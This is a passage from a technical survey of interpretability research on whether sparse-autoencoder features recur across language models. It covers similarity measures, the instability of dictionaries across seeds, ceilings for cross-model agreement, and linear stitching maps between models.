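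The SVCCA of 0.70 applies only to the pairs left after filtering, which in most of Lan and colleagues' comparisons were 10% to 30% of the original pairs. For layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B and layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, the method starts with 16,384 pairs. Removing those without a clear concept leaves 4,214, and then removing those with shared partners leaves 3,553, or 22% of the original pairs.

Lan and colleagues had a sensible reason for the biggest cut, since correlation can pair latents that respond to different things. Suppose a latent in one model fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" and a latent in the other fires on the one in "that cat ate!". The first might respond to names and the second to food, but correlation could pair them because both fire on exclamation marks. Lan and colleagues drop such pairs as noise, but acknowledge that the latents may represent real concepts, because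 the activation at the exclamation mark can reflect the words before it. The filter could therefore remove many features that depend on context and keep mostly those that a single word can identify.

The filters use only activations and tokens, while SVCCA compares decoder vectors, so they don't guarantee the result. But they do affect the scores. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the latents with shared partners raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

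The other 70% to 90% of latents are not necessarily unique to one model. The autoencoders may have divided the same features differently, or the sample of text may have been too small. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire only about twice in 22,500, too few times to match it reliably with its partner. The share of pairs that survives depends on the method, so it is not an estimate of how many features the models share.

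Random pairings are also an easy baseline to beat. Nearly all the layer comparisons score higher, except those involving the first layer, with p-values mostly below 0.01. With thousands of pairs, even a faint resemblance is statistically significant, so the size of a score is more informative than its p-value.

### Other generations, and groups of related concepts

Lan and colleagues also compared models from successive generations. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B had an SVCCA of 0.3 at layer 25, with only 7% of pairs kept. This low score is hard to attribute to the change of generation, because only one model was instruction-tuned and their SAEs differed in size and type. Layer 25 of 32 is also fairly late, and late layers in Gemma and Pythia had similar scores.

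Comparing whole layers may hide differences between subjects, so they then compared groups of related latents. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words on a subject, such as emotions, and selected latents with one of those words among their top five tokens. The table gives the SVCCA score for each group, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets. The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of the 70M model with layer 5 of the 160M model, and the Gemma column compares layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

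| Group | Pythia: pairs | Pythia: SVCCA | Pythia: RSA | Gemma: pairs | Gemma: SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
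| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

Every group scored significantly above the shuffled pairs except countries in Gemma, which had a p-value of 0.07. This exception is weak evidence that countries differ from the other groups, because with 21 pairs even a moderate similarity could miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Month names had an RSA of 0.76 in Pythia, far above any group in the table. Months have a fixed order, which gives them more structure that two models can share.

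The group names overstate what the latents represent. Among the 24 "emotion" latents in Pythia-70M, four fired on "free" and another four on "pain". The score of 0.83 shows that the two models arrange latents for a particular list of words in a similar way, but not that they have a similar concept of emotion.

When Son and colleagues merged groups of features, emotions with time scored 0.62 (0.13 when shuffled) and nature with people scored 0.63 (0.17), but countries with people scored only 0.03 (0.13). They suggest that models are unlikely to group countries and people together during training. This explanation is doubtful, since nature and people don't seem a more natural combination. They also used layer 10 of both models for the successful merges but layers 10 and 19 for the failed one, so the difference in depth could be responsible. And if the models had no shared arrangement, the score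 for countries with people should be close to the shuffled score, but it was well below it.

### A different architecture

Every pair described so far consists of two transformers. Wang and colleagues compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead keeps a running state that it updates at each token. The two models have equally wide residual streams, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same public text collection, the Pile.

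Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of Pythia and Mamba. They ran a million tokens through both models and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer.

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with new SAEs | 0.806 |
| A second Pythia-160M with another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
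| A random SAE of the same size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

Retraining the model with a new seed lowered the average by 0.081, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.044. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. For more than 60%, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each latent had twice as many candidates there, which may have raised the Mamba correlations slightly. Neurons again matched much less closely, with an average of 0.291. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for larger models (2.8 billion parameters) and for other types of SAE.

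The matches also came at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a Pythia latent's best match in Mamba was usually at about twice the layer number. The universal neurons in GPT-2 were also mostly in similar layers across seeds.

Wang and colleagues then compared a circuit, the steps by which a model carries out a task. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, a language model that later reads "Ada" tends to predict "Lovelace". Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the second head finds that position and copies "Lovelace" into the prediction.

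To see how Mamba does the same thing, Wang and colleagues replaced a few of its internal values at a time with values from a text in which the earlier pair was different. If this lowered the probability of the right answer, the replaced values were part of the circuit. The running state in layer 17 mattered most. Just before it, a step that combines a few neighbouring tokens merges "Ada" and "Lovelace" and writes both into the state. This happens one token late, at the word after "Lovelace", and they don't know why. They describe the algorithm as the same in both models, but they haven't measured how similar the two versions are.

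Pythia and Mamba come from different developers, but they were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. Models from rival companies usually differ in both. Lan and colleagues compared only models that share a tokenizer. They also tried pairing latents by meaning instead of by correlation, which worked in some cases and failed in others.

Window expansion, described above, gets around this by pairing activations across tokenizers. Another option is to compare the circuits that different models use for the same task. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* does this for comparing the size of numbers, using models from several families with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The high RSA scores that Koepke and colleagues found across six language models include comparisons between families, but they measure how similarly the models arrange captions and don't identify any particular shared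 feature.

### Which features recur?

The features that recur most reliably are simple ones. In GPT-2, the neurons in the largest group of universal neurons each respond to one word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* identifies a neuron that fires most strongly on that letter and more weakly on tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma as the previous token, to the token's position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Some respond to subjects, including medical abstracts and places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

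Universal neurons also appear to represent one feature each. They are usually inactive and occasionally activate very strongly, as expected if that feature is sparse. Most other neurons' activations follow a bell curve.

Wang and colleagues also found that simpler SAE latents tended to have better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. They had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from 1 to 4, based on the ten texts where it fired most strongly. Latents with correlations close to 1 mostly fired on individual tokens, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Those below about 0.2 were mostly impossible to interpret and may be noise from training.

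Latents with intermediate correlations are harder to judge. One pair for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.830. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.355, fired on the titles and parts of books, treatises and similar works. Both latents in the second pair respond to roughly the same theme, but each fires more strongly on different examples, which lowers the correlation. This can happen much more easily with a broad theme than with a fixed phrase. Complex features may therefore be shared more often than the correlations indicate, and simple features appear to be shared more often partly because of the measure used.

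For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. A low correlation might mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or only that it has a slightly different version.

### Why do the models agree?

Similar features may come from shared training data. Pythia and Mamba process text in very different ways, but they were trained on the same dataset, and their latents matched almost as well as those of two Pythia models. This suggests that the data and tokenizer matter more than the architecture, but doesn't prove it, because Wang and colleagues never changed the data while holding the architecture fixed.

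Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, propose using correlation to match SAE latents across models with identical designs and training budgets, each trained on only one language, different for each model. If a feature appeared in models that had never read the same language, shared training text could not explain it.

The text alone could produce similar latents, without the models learning anything. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights also find some latents that look interpretable, mostly ones that fire on a single token. Lan and colleagues tested this by comparing Pythia-70M with a copy whose weights they had randomised, apart from the word embeddings. Both similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The 1% is less striking because they trained these SAEs on far less text than the public ones, and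 with SAEs of this quality only 2% to 4% of pairs survived even between trained models. Still, the low scores suggest that most of the shared arrangement comes from what the models learn.

The effect of size is unclear. The share of neurons that are universal is over three times as high in GPT-2 small as in GPT-2 medium, so larger models might have a smaller share. But Pythia-160M, which is much closer in size to GPT-2 small, has almost the same share as GPT-2 medium. A 2023 blog post, *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, found higher correlations between models that were closer in size, but only for the first layer of three models.

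The kinds of neuron found at each depth are similar in models of a wide range of sizes. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years, become more common after the halfway point of the network, but neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them in the final layers. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. Models could follow this pattern without sharing any particular feature.

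A common teacher could also make models more alike. Google trained both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B by distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. This may have raised the SVCCA scores of 0.70 and 0.73, in addition to any effect of the models' shared data and tokenizer. Neither Gemma study included a pair trained without a teacher, so we can't tell from them how much distillation contributed.

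## How much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries rather than the models?

A latent may go unmatched because of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than the models. Comparing two models can't separate these causes, since both the model and the SAE change. Researchers therefore train two SAEs on the same model. The model's features are then the same for both, so any mismatch comes from the SAEs, and researchers find that this mismatch is large.

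### Two dictionaries of one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They compared two SAEs as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between the decoder vectors of every latent in the first SAE and every latent in the second. Then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
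2. Do the same with the encoder vectors.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a feed-forward layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The share of unmatched latents falls slowly as SAEs from more seeds are added. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits the decline levels off above zero, so some latents would probably remain unmatched however many SAEs they trained.

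The unmatched latents aren't all noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted which texts activate it. Latents that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE could easily have concluded that Pythia has no such feature.

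The share of matching latents also depends on how the SAEs are built. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered it, and longer training raised it. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with the usual L1 sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found matches for 94% of latents between SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small. It used ReLU SAEs and compared only the decoder vectors, which helps to explain the high share.

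A shared seed can also create agreement between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to earlier success in matching latents between adjacent layers. It is less clear whether the shared seed affects comparisons between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because SAEs for models of different widths can't start from identical vectors.

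### How often does each latent return?

A 42% match between two SAEs could mean that the same 42% of latents return every time, or that every latent returns 42% of the time. To tell these apart, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

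$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine} \ge 0.7 \text{ to latent } i}{95}$$

A latent with a close counterpart in 76 of the other 95 SAEs would have a probability of 0.8. The average was about 0.75, but many latents had close counterparts in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group had them in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They report 52% stable and 10% unstable in one set of figures, and 45% and 8% in another, for what appears to be the same setup. That leaves 38% or 47% of latents between the two cut-offs.

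Next, they tested how much each kind of latent matters by removing a set of latents from an SAE's reconstruction, putting the result back into GPT-2, and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. Stable latents fire more often (on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones), so they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the predictions far more, so the stable latents carry most of the signal.

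Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Explanations of unstable latents tend to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr", while explanations of stable latents more often describe phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone, with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases.

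Like Paulo and Belrose, they found that the type of SAE makes a big difference. The table gives results for GPT-2 at layer 7. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
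| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and accuracy. That can't be the full explanation, because the second ReLU SAE is almost as accurate as the smaller TopK one and considerably more stable, though it needs nearly three times as many active latents. Longer training helps only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

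### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable latent may belong to a region that every SAE covers, but with different directions each time. Suppose a model uses a plane in its activation space. One SAE covers this plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers it with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reconstruct any point in the plane. But every latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other set, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

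Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one SAE spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones (an effective 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80%). The main directions of this subspace in one SAE also approximated the unstable latents in the others well. A simple classifier trained on one SAE to separate unstable latents from the rest worked about as well on a new SAE.

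The subspace still has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, so the overlap alone is weaker evidence than it might seem. To check that the mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered a similar plane each time. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

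One-to-one matching between models can therefore miss real agreement. Two models could both have the plane in the example even though none of their latents match. Comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span would reveal the shared plane.

### Why are 30% and 0.75 so far apart?

The results from Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 are the same kind of quantity, because the average reappearance probability is also the share of latents that have a match in a typical second SAE. The results look contradictory, but the two studies used different matching rules on very different SAEs.

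Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. Under their rule, a latent with a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an encoder cosine of 0.6 has a match, while Paulo and Belrose would reject that match. Requiring one-to-one pairs matters much less, since both groups tried matching with and without that requirement and got nearly the same results.

The Llama dictionary was also eight times as large, and it described a feed-forward layer instead of the residual stream. Size alone can greatly change the share of latents that match across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a share of about 93% in an SAE with 15 latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active latents. We can't tell how much of the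 gap between 30% and 0.75 comes from the rule without applying both rules to the same SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) usefully reports both a looser and a stricter measure.

Decoder vectors alone can be misleading because they describe what a latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when the latent fires. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that encoders can differ even when decoders agree, and recommends also testing whether an SAE from one seed can reconstruct activations from another.

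*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested, on image models, whether similar latents from two SAEs of the same model have similar effects when removed. Li paired latents by their decoder vectors, removed each one separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. As a check, Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder vector but swapped the encoders among the latents. These pairs had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

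### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers often give larger models larger dictionaries, which adds another source of mismatch. Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size within a single model, GPT-2 small, using eight SAEs that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Researchers added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent held information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it novel. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now counted twice. A decoder cosine of 0.7 to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE separated the two cases fairly well. In Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4, so 0.7 may not carry over to other models.

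Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. So 43% of the latents in one dictionary can lack a close match in another dictionary of the same model because the other is half the size.

Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution, even though the model has no additional feature. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined latent has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them. This is barely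 above the usual threshold for a match, so a little noise would push it below.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the latents aren't just sums of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. If one model has a latent for "blue square" and another has separate latents for "blue" and "square", the mismatch might therefore come entirely from the dictionaries.

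### Plausible labels from untrained models

So far, the dictionaries have made models look less alike than they are. They can also have the opposite effect, because an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing can still produce latents with convincing labels.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with several randomised versions, including one with all the weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

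Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 latents from each SAE. Each explanation was scored by marking tokens in sample texts and asking the same model whether the marks were in the right places for that latent. In many settings, especially at larger sizes, the explanations scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. Only the control with fresh noise scored close to chance.

However, most latents in the random models fired on one token or a few, while latents in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represent more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score for explanations isn't evidence that SAEs have captured what trained models learned. They don't claim that SAEs fail to capture it.

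Suppose we find a latent labelled "the word 'rent'" in each of two models. An SAE could probably find such a latent in any network that receives the word in a consistent form, so the matching labels are weak evidence about what either model learned. Matching labels for a legal argument about tenancy would be better evidence.

Reproducibility is a better test than explanation scores of whether a latent reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many explanations still scored well, but most of the stable latents disappeared. This fits Lan and colleagues' finding that very few latents matched between a trained Pythia model and a randomised copy.

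### Measuring against a ceiling

Even two SAE dictionaries trained on the same model match only in part. The share of latents that match between them is therefore a more realistic ceiling than 100% when comparing dictionaries from two different models.

Suppose a fraction $s$ of model A's features also exist in model B, and an SAE has a probability $q$ of giving any particular feature its own latent. A second SAE on A will then match a share $q$ of the latents in the first. An SAE on B will match a share $s \times q$, because the feature has to exist in B and the SAE has to find it. If two dictionaries of A match on 30% of latents, and dictionaries of A and B match on 20% under the same rule, then

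$$s = \frac{s \times q}{q} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

The models reach two thirds of the attainable agreement. If we had ignored this limit, we might have concluded that they share only a fifth of their features.

This calculation assumes that SAEs find every feature with the same probability, which the results from GPT-2 contradict. At the other extreme, 30% of A's latents might return every time and the other 70% never. The two-thirds figure would then apply only to the 30%, and the match would be 20% whether the models shared all the features behind the remaining latents or none of them. It is therefore safer to say that the models reach two thirds of the attainable agreement than that they share two thirds of their features.

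The two comparisons also have to use the same text, type of SAE, dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training. B needs its own ceiling. If two dictionaries of B match on only 25%, then 20% is 80% of what is attainable for B. Chance matches should be subtracted from both figures. If 5% of latents match after shuffling, the ratio becomes (20 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 60%. The ceiling is also an estimate, so if it varies between 25% and 35% across pairs of seeds, the uncorrected ratio varies between 80% and 57%.

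The matching rule must also work for both comparisons, within one model and across models. Cosines between decoder vectors are meaningful only within one model, so we can't use the cosine-based 30% from Llama 3 8B as the ceiling for a study that matches latents across models by correlation. That study needs a ceiling based on correlation.

Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.681 between SAE features from Pythia and Mamba, compared with 0.806 between two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model. The cross-model score is 84% of the same-model score, or at least 79% if we subtract the score of a random SAE from both. The autoencoders account for about 61% of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, retraining the model for another 25%, and the change of architecture for 14%. Another version of the paper gives the two scores as 0.74 and 0.81, which would raise the autoencoders'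 share to 73%. Correlations don't strictly add up like this, but most of the mismatch in this experiment seems to come from the dictionaries.

Training a single dictionary on several models can reduce the mismatch that comes from the dictionaries. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives correlations 1.8 times as high as training separate SAEs.

### Controls for a claim about two models

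A study that claims two models share features, or don't, should include several controls:

- **Several SAEs per model, with different seeds.** These provide the ceiling and show which latents are stable. Two or three are enough for a rough ceiling, but sorting individual latents takes more. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.8 would still match in all of nine other SAEs about 13% of the time.
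- **A retrained copy of one model, where possible.** This separates the effect of a different family or architecture from the ordinary variation between training runs. Few outsiders can retrain a large commercial model, so for these the control may have to come from smaller ones.
- **Shuffled pairs and SAEs with random decoder vectors.** Li used both, and none of the pairs passed his test, so the passes among his real pairs were very unlikely to be due to chance.
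- **A randomly initialised model.** Any agreement that survives this control may come from the text or the architecture instead of from what the models learned.
- **More than one dictionary size and matching threshold.** If the result changes a lot, it may depend on how finely each SAE divides its features.
- **A comparison of subspaces for the latents without a match.** If these cover the same region in both models, after a suitable mapping between their coordinates, the models may agree where their latents don't.

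## Can a linear map carry features from one model to another?

If every model needs its own dictionary, comparing two models also means comparing their dictionaries. Researchers can avoid this by training a map from model A's activations to model B's. They can then use the map to transfer what they have already found in A, such as a latent, a steering vector or a probe (a direction used to read from activations whether a concept is present). The map is usually linear plus an offset, so it can rotate, stretch and shift A's activations but can't compute much itself. Whatever still works in B after the transfer should therefore have come mostly from A.

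### Joining two half-networks

Model stitching tests such a map by building a working network out of two halves. An input goes through the first layers of A, the map $T$ turns the resulting activations into vectors of the width that B expects, and the later layers of B compute the output. Both models stay frozen, so training changes only the map. The stitching penalty is how much worse the combined network performs than B does alone:

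$$\text{penalty} = L(B_{\text{late}} \circ T \circ A_{\text{early}}) - L(B)$$

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 with image classifiers. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the method into a general tool for comparing networks. When they joined image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation, the error rate rose by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they joined them at. When they joined a network trained with labelled images to one trained without labels, it rose by at most about 5 points.

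The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to turn any representation into any other. Bansal and colleagues checked that theirs was simple enough by using an untrained network as the front half. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they also trained all the layers after the map, they could no longer reliably tell a trained front half from an untrained one.

Unlike measures such as CKA, stitching can ignore irrelevant parts of an activation. If we appended a thousand random numbers to each of A's activations, CKA would fall, but a stitch could drop them. Stitching also has a direction. Bansal and colleagues improved weaker networks by giving them the front half of a network trained on more data, whereas a symmetric measure could have shown only that the two networks differed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two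 approaches by deriving a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA.

### Why might a linear map be enough?

The last step of a language model gives a reason to expect linear maps to work. For a text $x$, the model computes a final vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers. It also has an output vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and it gives each token the probability

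$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this kind always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map links their final vectors. The proof is short:

1. Divide the probability of one token, $a$, by that of another, $b$, and take the logarithm. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves $(g(a) - g(b)) \cdot f(x)$.
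2. Both models give the same probabilities, so this number is the same in both, for every text.
3. Do this for $M$ pairs of tokens. The result is $M$ equations, or $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, where the columns of $L$ and $L'$ are the differences between output vectors in the two models.
4. If both matrices are invertible, then $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x)$. The matrix in front of $f(x)$ doesn't depend on the text, so one linear map works for all texts.

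Step 4 needs what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, that the vocabulary supplies $M$ pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent. This condition is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a final vector of 768 to 1,600 numbers, depending on its size. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version without it in *All or None*. They studied linear patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They found that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same output probabilities have such a pattern or none do.

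The other assumptions are much harder to meet. The two models have to give exactly the same probabilities, which no two separately trained models do. Their final vectors also need to have the same width. The width fixes how many independent patterns the log-probabilities contain, so two models of different widths that both meet the diversity condition can't give identical probabilities. The theorem also covers only the final vector, not the middle layers, where most interpretability work takes place.

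Roeder and colleagues tested how well the result holds for real models by comparing four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The SVCCA similarity between the models' representations was clearly higher at the last layer than at three earlier ones, as the theorem suggests, even though the models differ in width and predictions.

Nearly meeting the assumptions isn't necessarily enough, though. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed how to build pairs of models whose probabilities are as close as we like, by the usual measure (KL divergence), while no linear map comes close to linking their final vectors. They start with one model and shuffle the output vectors among the tokens, moving the final vectors along with them. Each text keeps its most likely next token, but the runners-up change, so a text with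 "March" as its first choice might now have "walking" as its second choice instead of "April". They then make all the output vectors longer, which pushes nearly all the probability onto the top token. The difference in runners-up almost disappears from the probabilities but remains in the geometry of the vectors.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in real image classifiers that performed about equally well. The effect may be weaker in language models, since many texts have several plausible next tokens, and two models that ranked these differently would give visibly different probabilities. On synthetic data, wider networks also tended to have more similar representations.

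A linear map between two models' representations doesn't show that either one captures the true factors behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues related two learned representations to each other, not to those factors.

### Two maps trained together

Chen and colleagues tried linear maps in the middle of language models, well outside the conditions of the theorem. They paired a smaller model A with a larger model B and trained two maps at once, one going up and one going down:

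$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = U h_A + u, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = D h_B + d$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' residual stream activations at the same token of the same text. The loss has four terms, each a mean squared error (MSE):

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A) \\ & + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B) \end{aligned}$$

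The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activations. The last two train the maps to undo each other, so that a vector mapped to the other model and back ends up close to its original value. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and trained on activations from 180,000 web texts. For each pair of models, they fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA.

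This loss does not reward good next-token predictions, so the stitched models' predictions are a fair test of the maps. The table gives the average next-token loss and, in brackets, the increase over the loss of the model that finishes the computation.

| Pair, with the layers joined | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3) and 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
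| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these predictions as close to those of the original models, and attribute the gap to the weaker model limiting the stronger one. This fits GPT-2, where the stitch from small to medium does about as well as GPT-2 small alone. It can't be the full explanation for Pythia and Gemma, because stitching the small model to the large one gives worse predictions than either model alone.

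The percentages also understate the damage, because the loss is a logarithm. When the loss of Gemma 2 9B rises from 2.36 to 3.28, the probability it gives the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. In the other direction, from 9B to 2B, the probability falls by a factor of only about 1.2.

Mapping activations from the small model to the large one and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, because the large model's space has room for a full copy of the small model's activation. A linear map could store the activation there and recover it even if the models had nothing in common. The opposite round trip is harder because it compresses the activation, from 3,584 numbers to 2,304 in Gemma. It raised the loss by 13% in Gemma, 4.7% in Pythia and 1.4% in GPT-2.

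### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

With both maps, a sparse autoencoder trained on the small model can work on the large one. We map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Since the maps are linear apart from their offsets, we can fold them into the SAE's own weights:

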